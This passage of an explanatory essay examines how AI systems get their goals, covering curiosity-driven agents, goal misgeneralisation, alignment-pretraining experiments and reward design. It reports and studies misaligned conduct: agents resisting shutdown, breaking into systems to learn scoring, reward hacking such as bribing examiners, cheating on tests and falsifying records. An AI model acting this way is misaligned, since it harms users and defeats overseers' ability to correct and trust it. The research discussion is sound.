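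Cloos and colleagues deleted particular entries to find out whether the notes were responsible. The island starts with enough blocks for two five-block towers, and throwing the rock hard produces more. When they removed one agent's notes on this trick, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents had also discovered that throwing a block while jumping sends it much higher, which the designers did not know was possible. The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent had recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted that entry.

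This is good evidence that the agents learned something useful from what they chose to do, but it isn't evidence that play teaches better than assigned work, because no group spent the 30 hours practising assigned tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the activity was unprompted. Each agent had a file describing it as naturally curious and easily bored. Five further agents worked without this file and with a much shorter prompt, and the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But those agents still had the memory files and the automatic message telling them to continue. Agents in an earlier experiment, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), were likewise told that they had no task, but also that they "must proactively choose what to explore".

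The choice of model mattered more than the curiosity file. Five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6, given the same instructions as the original 13, did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents laid out a pattern. The tendency probably depends on how developers trained the model, though the experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced it. The content, such as bowling, Christmas trees and constellations, comes from human culture, much as Colas and colleagues would expect of an agent that gets its goals through language.

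### Prompting a model or training it

The researchers in these three experiments only prompted ChatGPT, Qwen3-4B and Claude Opus 4.7, which had already been trained, so the models' weights didn't change. LMA3 learned by changing its stored action sequences, and the other two systems learned by changing their text files. Javed's complaint that a model with fixed weights can't keep learning applies less to agents like Eko, though the model behind Eko still has no information about the island unless it reads the notes.

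*MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language model. It starts from an agent that learns by reinforcement learning as it acts, and lets the agent predict its own learning progress and use the prediction to choose among goals stated in language. The system therefore combines a formal drive with goals in words. Keller's simulated zebrafish are also trained, but contain no language model.

An agent that sets its own goals does not necessarily plan its own learning. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) distinguishes an agent that plans what and how to learn from one that follows a plan programmed by people. LMA3 partly follows a plan made by people, because the researchers decided that it should wait 4,000 attempts before ChatGPT proposed anything new.

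Nachkov and colleagues conclude that prompting isn't enough and propose using reinforcement learning to teach models to choose worthwhile tasks and remember the results. Cloos and colleagues suggest using curiosity-based methods to strengthen the tendency to play. Neither group proposes replacing next-token prediction.

### When the system's goals differ from people's

A system that chooses its own goals may choose some that people don't share. Suppose the energy company rewarded its billing agent for information gain. If the agent could not predict how customers react to losing their electricity, it would learn more from cutting somebody off than from correcting another bill, and its reward would not account for the harm to the customer.

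A drive for variety also gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent that chooses among four actions each hour has 20 bits of variety over ten hours, but only 10 if it is switched off after five. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* counts self-preservation among the theory's successes, because animals avoid death. Bengio and others fear self-preservation in AI systems. An agent trained with ordinary rewards may also resist shutdown, but its task can end, whereas the review describes intrinsic motivation as an objective that persists after every particular goal.

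Active inference partly addresses this problem, since a strong preference can outweigh curiosity, as it did for the mouse in its nest. An agent that strongly preferred customers to have power would not disconnect one just to see what happened. But somebody would have to list every such preference, and motivation from within was attractive in the first place because making that list is difficult.

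Colas and colleagues propose human language as a source of goals that people care about, though they don't present it as a safeguard. Some goals people care about are harmful, such as defrauding one another, and even a kitchen simulation produced the goal of wasting food. Feedback from users can correct an agent's choices. When Nachkov and colleagues asked their agent for more original tasks, it adjusted its next task but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

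Cloos and colleagues accept that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken human oversight. They propose that agents play only in suitable settings, such as a sealed simulation that records everything, and not while driving a car on the road. They also want developers to work on play together with existing safety methods. Storing what an agent learns in plain-text notes helps somewhat, because people can read and delete them, but deleting notes can't remove a tendency in the model's weights.

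They imagine an agent playing first, as a child does, and working on assigned tasks later. The agent would then have to stop choosing its own activities when someone gives it a task. Their tests are mildly encouraging, since agents that had spent 30 hours choosing their own activities took up the goals they were given and usually did better than agents without that experience. But none of those goals required an agent to give up something it was already trying to do.

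## Whether the training objective settles a model's goals

The proposals so far change the loss, the text or the reward to try to change what the model pursues, but researchers disagree about how closely a model's goals follow from its training objective. Sutton and the LessWrong post about masks base their conclusions on the next-token loss, while Marks and colleagues look mainly to the characters in the training text. Someone who wants to know what a model will pursue should study the loss on the first view, but the text on the second, since most base models share much the same loss.

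### Different goals with the same score

A loss or reward depends only on what the model outputs in its training cases. Two models that give the same outputs in those cases get the same score, even if they work differently inside or would behave differently in other cases.

Suppose the energy company gives its billing assistant a reward of 1 for a correct bill and 0 for an incorrect one, and every customer in the training cases knows what she owes. An assistant that calculates the right amount averages 1, and so does one that bills each customer whatever she says she owes. They behave differently only when a customer is wrong. If 2 of every 100 training cases include a mistaken customer, the assistant that always agrees averages 0.98, and training favors the one that calculates. The reward formula is the same in both situations, so whether it can separate the two goals depends on the training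 cases.

The objective still disfavours any goal that would lower the score in training, and it can change which behaviour scores best, as it did with the honest and fraudulent letters. But several goals may fit the training cases equally well. Which one the model adopts then depends on other factors, such as what it learned earlier or which solution training finds first.

The maze agent that might have been looking for red things was a thought experiment. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed the same problem in agents they had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system's skills carry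 over to a new situation but serve a goal its designers didn't intend. Checking the reward would not have revealed the problem, because the reward was correct in every training level.

### What reward does to a system

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same year that reward shapes a system but doesn't necessarily become the system's goal. When the billing assistant earns a 1, the training program strengthens whatever computation led to the answer, whether the assistant was working through the meter readings or guessing what the checker would accept. After training, the assistant receives no reward and runs on the weights it has. By the same argument, a model trained on the next-token loss needn't have a low loss as a goal.

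Turner's argument removes a reason to assume that trained systems pursue reward, but some of them may still do so. An agent that has worked out how its tasks are scored can do well by aiming at the score, and training would strengthen that aim too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a hacking test seemed driven mainly by learning how the scoring worked.

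### The same loss with different text

If the training text influences which goal a model learns when several fit the loss equally well, then changing the text while keeping the same loss function should change the model's behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, using the next-token loss throughout.

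The first model trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove documents about AI or hostile machines, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the data. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the bad option or the good one, and the text explains why it rejected the alternative. The documents were written as news reports, research papers or science fiction.

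The test had 4,174 questions. Each question stated that the model was an AI, described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model had to design its successor. It could give the successor the goals its developers had specified, or give it the model's own goals and mislead evaluators about having done so. In every question, the misaligned action offered something that would help with many different goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

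The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar material and generated thousands of training documents about situations like the one in each question. They drew the other 1,503 from a textbook and generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the rate on the article questions after post-training, with a prompt describing the model as "helpful, honest, and harmless".

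| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI-related documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The accounts of well-behaved AI helped a lot, including on questions with no matching documents. Removing AI-related documents helped much less. This is convenient for developers, because adding documents is easier than finding every harmful one. The accounts of misaligned AI made the model somewhat worse on the article questions, but not on the textbook questions.

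All four models then had the same post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning). The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still did much better than the ordinary one, at 9% against 34%. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI finished at 21%, better than both the ordinary model and the filtered one.

Tice and colleagues suggest that training a model early on text about bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which resembles what Sam and colleagues found with harmful text. But when Tice and colleagues added the misaligned accounts only during midtraining, or only in the last 1% of base-model training, the base models chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time, respectively. After post-training, the rates were 42% and 43%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So the same kind of document made the finished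 model better or worse depending on how it was added to training. The late versions also used about a tenth as much of this text, so timing may not be the only reason.

The researchers did not repeat the runs because training each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $35,000. Without repeats, nobody knows how much two models trained on the same text would differ by chance. A gap of 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point gap between 45% and 51% could be.

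### What two-choice questions can't show

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary base model's 45% is weak evidence that it was inclined to misbehave. It may have had no clear preference, or it may have strongly favored the misaligned action on some questions and the aligned one on others. The drop to 9% shows that the added documents gave it a consistent preference for the aligned action.

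That preference could reflect only what the model has learned from the documents, which repeatedly describe what AI systems do in situations like these. A model that has learned only that the AI in such a text usually takes the honest option would choose it too, just as a model trained on many letters to shops would predict a request for a refund. Tice and colleagues describe the questions as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave.

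Nobody can tell from a single letter, A or B, whether a model is steering towards an outcome, because the question puts no obstacle in the model's way and the model gives up nothing by choosing well. The billing assistant might answer that it would never falsify a meter reading, then falsify one a few hours into a job when every honest attempt has failed the check. Tice's group acknowledge that more realistic tests would need long tasks and tools, which their models are too weak to handle.

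In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to extend this work. OpenAI researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the same documents. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks to teach all three to reason, with no safety training.

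The three versions ranked in the expected order on the two-choice questions, but with smaller gaps than before. The first two versions scored about the same on five of the seven tests that used conversation, and on one of the other two, the version that had read about misaligned AI behaved better. The three versions didn't differ significantly on average across a set of tasks they had to carry out, which included programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

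The effect thus weakened as the tests came closer to measuring the model's actions. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since OpenAI added the documents only in midtraining and followed them with a different kind of post-training. But they suggest that much of the drop from 45% to 9% is specific to questions that resemble the documents.

### Looking for a goal in behaviour and inside the model

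People mean at least two things when they say that a model has a goal. Some mean that its behaviour reliably leads to an outcome. Others mean that it represents the outcome internally and chooses actions by comparing that representation with what it perceives. A model could have a goal in the first sense but not the second.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers prompted the model to reach a marked square on a grid with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

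On the smallest grids, 97% of the agent's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79% on the largest. Performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start with the goal, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as always heading right. Similar changes had revealed such a habit in the CoinRun agents. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key first and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

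The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its moves that weren't on a shortest path were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

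The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the agent's internal activity. It identified about 70 to 75% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal slightly wrong, but within two squares on average. Of the agent's moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been correct on the reconstructed one. An agent that moves efficiently toward the goal's location in its internal representation of the grid is still pursuing the goal, so counting such moves as failures would understate how goal-directed it is.

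However, the reconstructed map only partly explains the agent's moves. They were correct 82.5% of the time according to that map and about 87% according to the real grid, so the agent must have been using information that the reconstruction missed. The map accounted for more of the moves when the researchers considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one.

They also tried to predict the agent's moves from its internal activity. After the agent had reasoned, they could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Before it reasoned, they could predict five moves in a row 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. The agent therefore seems to have a rough plan before it starts to reason, and to focus on the next step by the time it finishes.

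None of this shows that the map or the plan causes the agent's moves. When the researchers edited the network's internal activity to shift the agent or the goal, the agent's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. They describe the causal link as an open problem.

The experiment is good evidence that a language model agent can steer towards an outcome in varied circumstances. It can't show which part of training made that possible, because the researchers studied one finished model and didn't vary its loss or its training text. The particular goal came from the prompt, while the model's tendency to go for the key presumably came from training.

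### Values written into the training text

In several experiments in 2026, researchers wrote down the intended values and trained on them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) began with a constitution, a document that sets out how an assistant should behave. They had a language model comment on web pages in the first person, as an assistant with those values would. They inserted the comments into about 10% of the training documents, half of them harmful and half harmless, and trained with the ordinary next-token loss. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text.

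The most useful comparison is between a model given these comments throughout pretraining and one given them only at the end. Both models learned to predict exactly the same tokens and then had the same post-training. The researchers then gave them moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report that results were fabricated in the trial of a life-saving drug or hide this so that patients can keep taking it.

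Minder and colleagues used the models' choices to rank 16 values. The model with comments throughout put truthfulness and justice first. The model with late comments put learning and creativity first, as did models that had never seen the comments. The model with comments throughout also chose the risky option less often than the model with late comments, by about 4 points with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points with 3 billion. Late comments worked at least as well as comments throughout in helping models resist users who try to trick them into harmful answers.

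These two models had the same loss formula and target tokens but ended up with different priorities. So the objective and the text together may not determine a model's values, because the order of the text also matters. One complication is that the late model saw the commented documents twice, the second time only as context for the comments. Tice's group also found less benefit from starting early. After post-training, their models chose the misaligned action about 9% of the time whether the good examples had appeared throughout training or only in its last 1%. Minder's group inferred values from two-choice dilemmas, so their results have some of the same limits.

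In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3 Flash to have a short list of traits. They report that fine-tuning on conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training examples.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. It uses an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews under a charter. To qualify for a run, a crew must have enough skill and any speciality the run needs, and must have done fewer than three runs that week. The run goes first to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules settle ties. The rival motive is to hire the cheapest crew, though the charter never mentions cost.

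Some models were first trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and others on as much text about clerks who save money. All of them were then trained to choose crews, using 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the loss couldn't distinguish between the two motives. In new cases where the motives led to different crews, the largest model, with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter text, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the text about saving money. The earlier text determined which motive the model followed.

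The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% in the second. Baines and colleagues conclude that training on written motives is brittle, since real post-training data will contain mistakes. On the first model's new examples, a clerk who always follows the charter gets at most 8,028 of 8,192 right, while one who always picks the cheapest crew gets all of them. The written motive had determined which goal the model followed only while both motives fit the examples equally well and so gave the same loss.

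The model trained on the 164 examples had switched to choosing the cheapest crew, but it could still reproduce the charter's clauses. Its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as those of the model trained without the examples. Asking it about its values would therefore have given a wrong prediction of its choices.

Models also followed written rules poorly when the examples never showed them. In another experiment, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the largest model complied 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, the rates were 37% and 26%. Both models complied less when the researchers replaced the midtraining text's worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions. The researchers trained only one model in most conditions, and the world and task are simple,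 so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. They also expect that large AI companies have better methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Preference labels specify goals as well, often without anyone putting them into words. Developers commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its output as the reward. Suppose the people who compare answers for the energy company like to feel reassured, and the reward works out as

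reward = 0.4 × correct + 0.6 × reassuring

with each quality scored from 0 to 1. A curt, correct answer earns 0.4 and a soothing, wrong one earns 0.6. Nobody decided that reassurance should count for more than accuracy, but training will favour it.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, developed a way to recover such a formula. Their method uses copies of a language model saved at intervals while it trained on the reward. A second language model compares the copies' answers and proposes, in plain words, what the reward was encouraging. The method keeps the proposal that explains most of what is still unexplained, then checks that other models can score answers for that quality and that the scores follow a steady trend over training. It then repeats the process to find the next quality.

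With popular public reward models, the resulting lists accounted for more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case study, Chen and colleagues found that the reward encouraged a model to be more permissive about discussing illegal acts, alongside the qualities developers would want. They use language models as proposers and judges, so the method may miss things that such models tend to overlook. For the reasons Turner gave, a list can also predict the reward well without describing what the trained model aims for.

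### When the specifications conflict

A developer therefore specifies a model's goals in several places at once, through the training text, the preference labels, the graders, the written statement of values and the prompt. In ordinary cases, these may all agree. Suppose the energy company's written values forbid changing a meter reading, its preference labels come from customers who like lower bills, its checker tests only whether a bill matches the recorded reading, and its prompt tells the assistant to close complaints quickly. For a simple complaint, sending a correct bill satisfies all four. But if a customer insists that an accurate reading is too high, lowering the recorded figure would please her, pass the check and close the complaint, and would break only the written rule.

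The experiments do not show which specification usually prevails. The volume of text does not reliably predict this, since 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens. In the grid world, the prompt usually overrode the model's tendency to go to the key. Prompts had less effect in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. After post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 41% of the time when the prompt called it an AI assistant and 34% when the prompt added "helpful, honest, and harmless". With the first prompt, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose that action 12% of the time.

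Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* considers which written values a model might learn even if training doesn't go as intended. The model is most likely to learn values that come up often early in training and take little skill to apply. Alternatively, it might learn most of the written values, with exceptions wherever breaking one earns a lot of reward. In the billing example, it would be honest except about meter readings. The paper gives an argument for this but no experiment, though the clerk that praised the charter and hired the cheapest crew is a mild case of something similar.

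Developers need tests and training data in which the specifications conflict, because cases where they all agree reveal little about a model's goals. They also need to decide which specification should take priority in each conflict. Such cases would have exposed the CoinRun agents' mistake, and in training they make the loss lower when the model pursues the intended goal. But nobody can list every conflict in advance, and the clauses missing from the charter examples show how unevenly a model may fill the gaps.

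### Separating the objective from the data

Tice's and Minder's groups kept the loss fixed, so their results can't show how much the loss matters. Baines and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving a model with 26 billion weights the same ambiguous task in two ways, either as correct answers to imitate or as problems where a correct answer earned a reward. Under imitation, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a comparison model. Under reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models reasoned in writing, the one that had read about the charter sometimes quoted it word for word and still picked the cheapest crew.

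This suggests that the way a model learns a task affects which motive it ends up with, even when both methods count the same answers as correct. But besides changing the objective, the new method replaced the supplied answers with the model's own, including its mistakes. The two models also differed in both the charter and the amount of training data, since one was trained on 190 million tokens and the other on 50 million.

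A cleaner experiment would start every run from the same base model and give half the runs documents about the charter and the other half an equal amount about saving money. The researchers would then collect one fixed pool of right and wrong answers to the ambiguous problems, and train in three ways:

- imitate the right answers in the pool
- raise the probability of the right answers in the pool and lower that of the wrong ones
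- let the model write its own answers, and train on them with the second rule

The first two methods use the same pool with different objectives, so a difference in their results would come from the objective, including its use of the wrong answers. The second and third methods share an objective, so a difference in their results would come from the model producing its own data. If the documents alone determine the motive, the gap between charter readers and money savers should be the same under all three methods. If the objective alone determines it, models trained by the same method should choose alike whichever documents they read.

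The final tests should use cases where the two motives conflict, in tasks long enough for the model to meet obstacles and try again. The researchers would also have to run each condition five times, which would require 30 models for two sets of documents and three methods. Starting from a shared base model would cost less than training all 30 from scratch, which would cost about a million dollars at the size Tice and colleagues used.

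## Whether motivation would be any less designed

Even in that cleaner experiment, researchers would write the documents, pool the answers and decide what earns a reward. Some people hope that a system with its own motivation would need less of this, although its drives would also need a source. A call for research proposals from the John Templeton Foundation describes a "glaring difference" between organisms and machines. In organisms, intrinsic drives and goals fuel learning, while machine learning usually relies on objective functions that programmers set.

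### Where a drive comes from

A curious agent needs a rule for what counts as interesting, and somebody has to write it. An active-inference agent needs outcomes to prefer. If a program finds the rule or the preferences, somebody wrote that program and decided which results it should keep. Having another program write the first one only raises the same question about the other program, so this is a regress argument.

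Wolfgang Stegemann makes a similar objection to active inference in a comment on *AI and Agency*, a Brains Blog interview with Karl Friston, who developed the theory. He says active inference presupposes value and purpose without explaining how they arise. Homeostatic theories, which say animals find it rewarding to return something like body temperature to a set level, have the same gap. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these theories leave evolution to explain the set levels.

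The regress argument proves less than it seems to, because people build machines, and so any chain of causes behind a machine's drives includes a person. A child's goals also trace back to her parents' decision to have her, but nobody would say they designed her wish to become a dentist. Whether a goal was designed depends on how much the people at the start of the chain decided about it.

### Drives found by search

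In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), three researchers noted that reinforcement learning works the same way whatever the source of the reward. They proposed judging a reward by its results. Researchers choose a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, and a range of environments. An agent that learns from the reward r has a life history h, and the optimal reward is

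r* = the r with the highest expected F(h)

The agent learns only from r, so r can reward things that F ignores.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty, but some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat enough.

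The second experiment produced something like play. An agent could open two boxes, and if there was food inside, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less while a box was half open, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and had already learned how to open them when food arrived. The search kept this drive, which an observer would have called curiosity during the early steps, because it raised a score the researchers had chosen.

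Barto and colleagues place rewards on a continuum according to how directly each reward relates to evolutionary success. In these experiments, eating raises fitness directly, drinking makes eating possible, and opening an empty box helps only much later.

*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning*, a 2019 review, describes a study by Schembri and colleagues in which simulated robots had a childhood and an adulthood. As children, they learned skills from evolved rewards. As adults, they used those skills to follow coloured paths on the floor, and their success determined which childhood rewards survived. A robot's early drives were therefore internal to it, but it had them because the researchers wanted robots that could follow paths.

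### What evolution and learning contribute in people

Human drives come from a process that nobody set up. Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI systems that learn from rewards, writes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that evolution gave the brain an innate reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. During her life, a person learns a value function, as Sutton's chess player does, and her particular goals depend on what she has learned.

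People's learned values can conflict with their reward function. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, and so change their reward function to suit their values. Evolution therefore didn't determine people's goals, even though it determined their drives.

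Byrnes thinks the innate part includes social drives. He imagines someone seeing a man queue for ice cream. A person without social drives learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, which is useful only if she already wants some. Most people also feel some pull to do as others do, especially people they admire. Byrnes thinks that more than 95% of people have such drives, and that without them a clever person could understand everyone else's feelings and still not care.

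Other accounts give learning more weight. Singh and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that animals explore and play even when exploring has never led to food, which counts against the idea that they learn curiosity from such rewards. A stronger alternative is that goals come from culture. Patel's example of Arctic seal hunting comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose point, as Patel tells it, is about the skills people copy from their elders. The point extends naturally to goals. A child in a hunting community may come to want to be a great seal hunter, though her genes contain nothing about that ambition. On this view, people get their goals by copying others, and evolution supplied little more than the readiness to copy.

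Byrnes would reply that people don't copy everyone. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if she sees a person she admires doing it, and less likely if she sees a person she despises doing it, so this kind of copying already depends on a motive. He also rejects the idea that people who usually benefit from cooperating will come to value it for its own sake. He thinks attempts to teach sociopaths empathy mostly made them better at faking it.

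The accounts differ mainly over how much is innate, and the queue shows how both could be right. An innate drive may explain why someone wants to fit in, while culture explains why fitting in means queueing. Byrnes's argument is weak here because he says nobody knows how the social part of the brain's reward function works, so he infers it from behaviour that learning might partly explain. His drug example shows that learned values can override a reward, which makes it more plausible that a habit of cooperation could outlast the benefits that produced it.

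If engineers discovered how human social drives work, they could write those drives into a machine. The machine's motivation might then match a person's exactly, but it would still be more designed than the person's, because the engineers could have left those drives out.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

People normally write the rule by which an agent learns from its rewards. In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues wrote in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that it was still an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic parts of such rules, including value functions. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind later had a machine discover a complete rule, which they call DiscoRL (*Nature*, 2025).

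They replaced the handwritten loss with a second neural network, the meta-network, which calculates how each agent should change. The meta-network started with random weights, so its first learning rule was random. Many agents then learned by this rule, each in its own environment. The training program estimated how well they performed, changed the meta-network to improve their performance, and repeated the process. The agents also made predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning. Some of these turned out to anticipate large rewards and how random the agent's later choices would be.

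A version trained on 57 Atari games also worked on two collections of environments that were not used in its training. DeepMind reports that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks, and that they improved with more varied training environments.

Nobody wrote the loss that trained these agents, so this is an exception to the idea that people always write a system's training objective. But the agents still got their rewards from the games, and the meta-network changed in whatever way improved their performance. The researchers had discovered a better way to learn how to win games whose makers had already decided what counted as winning.

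Machines can also write the rewards. *R^2E* (2026) describes a system in which a language model combines the two best reward functions found so far into a new one. People wrote the model's prompt, which requires each part of the reward to correspond to a clear behaviour, such as avoiding collisions.

### Rewards taken from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents should learn mostly from what happens when they act. It objects to rewards based on human "prejudgement", as when an expert rates a cake recipe without anyone baking it, because an agent trained that way can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. It proposes grounded rewards, which measure results, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. For the billing assistant, such a reward might depend on whether the wrong charge is gone a month later.

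Many measures could serve as the reward, including profit, exam results, heart rate and energy use, so something has to choose among them. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with its user and environment as input and outputs a reward. If the user asks for help learning Spanish, the network might base the reward on her exam results. Her feedback would then adjust the network, so that the system optimises her satisfaction at the top level and the chosen measures below it. In a footnote, they say her feedback could be treated as the single overall reward, with the system building its own intrinsic reward to help maximise it. This closely resembles using a fitness function to search for an agent's drives, except that the user supplies the fitness score.

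An agent can thus learn from experience how well it is doing only after somebody has decided what to count. Sutton seems to accept this. When Patel asked him what the reward for a general learning agent would be, he said, "The reward function is arbitrary." For a squirrel, it might be getting nuts. He thought the reward should also include a growing understanding of the environment, as a form of intrinsic motivation.

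Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but thinks the proposed rewards would be disastrous. A fitness agent rewarded for its user's step count could strap her step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for her Spanish results could bribe the examiner. An agent rewarded for her feedback could force her to give good feedback. A second level that chooses among a hundred measures doesn't help if every combination has a dangerous optimum. Developers can now switch off an agent that misbehaves, change its reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once agents can foresee the intervention and plan around it.

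Byrnes's examples show that these rewards are easy to exploit, but not that trained agents would exploit them. As Turner argued, a system shaped by a reward needn't adopt the reward as its goal. Byrnes accepts that the learned goal may differ from the reward, but sees no reason to expect the difference to make the agent safe. He relies on argument rather than experiments, and he doesn't claim the problem is insoluble. But Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch, without a reward function that would meet his objections.

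Byrnes also insists that people write reward functions in code, where a phrase like "support human well-being" has no exact meaning. Developers can now have a language model judge an agent's work from instructions in English, as Tan and colleagues did. Byrnes would say this changes how an agent can cheat but doesn't prevent cheating. The dispute is about whether anyone can write a good enough reward. Both sides assume that somebody has to write one or build the network that computes it.

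### Norms that come from staying alive

The enactive tradition in cognitive science offers a more radical solution. A bacterium constantly rebuilds its own membrane and chemistry, and it dies if it stops. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison is bad, although nobody decided so. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that this self-production alone distinguishes only between living and dying. For things to go better or worse for an organism, it must also detect when it is approaching the limits of survival and act to avoid them, an ability he called adaptivity.

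In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned these ideas into requirements for artificial intelligence. A system with its own norms would have to produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, and regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay viable. A robot programmed to recharge when its battery is low doesn't meet these requirements, because its designer decided that a low charge is bad, and the robot remains the same machine when the battery is flat.

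On this view, not every standard needs an author, so the regress stops. An engineer who built an artificial cell wouldn't have to add a rule that food is good for it, because that would follow from what the cell is.

A candle flame also keeps itself going. It melts the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if it stops, but few people would say that it has norms. Di Paolo can answer that the flame doesn't detect a threat and adjust to it. His account then depends largely on regulation, and a system can regulate itself towards something other than survival. A billing agent might detect that a reading is only an estimate, request a real one and try again if the first request fails. An enactivist who wants to exclude the agent has to say that its standard came from somebody else. But people's standards also came from outside them, through evolution and upbringing, and those standards still count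 as their own, even when they lead someone to risk her life to save a stranger.

An enactivist could reply that her goals matter to her because she is a living thing with something to lose. That may be what it takes for anything to matter to a system, but the engineer still chooses what the artificial cell is made of and what it feeds on. If the cell needs copper, then copper is good for it, and the engineer has decided that as surely as if he had written it down. A machine whose survival was at stake would also have a reason to resist being switched off, and no particular reason to care about electricity bills.

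### Choosing the goal, the drive or the process

People can design a system's goals by choosing the goal itself, a drive, or a process that produces drives. If the energy company rewards correct bills, it has chosen the goal. The system may learn a different goal, as the CoinRun agents did, but the company knows what to test for.

If the company rewards its agent for reducing uncertainty, it has chosen a drive for the agent. That drive might lead the agent to check meter records or to disconnect a customer. The company can still adjust the drive, but small differences in it may matter, as they did with the thirst penalty.

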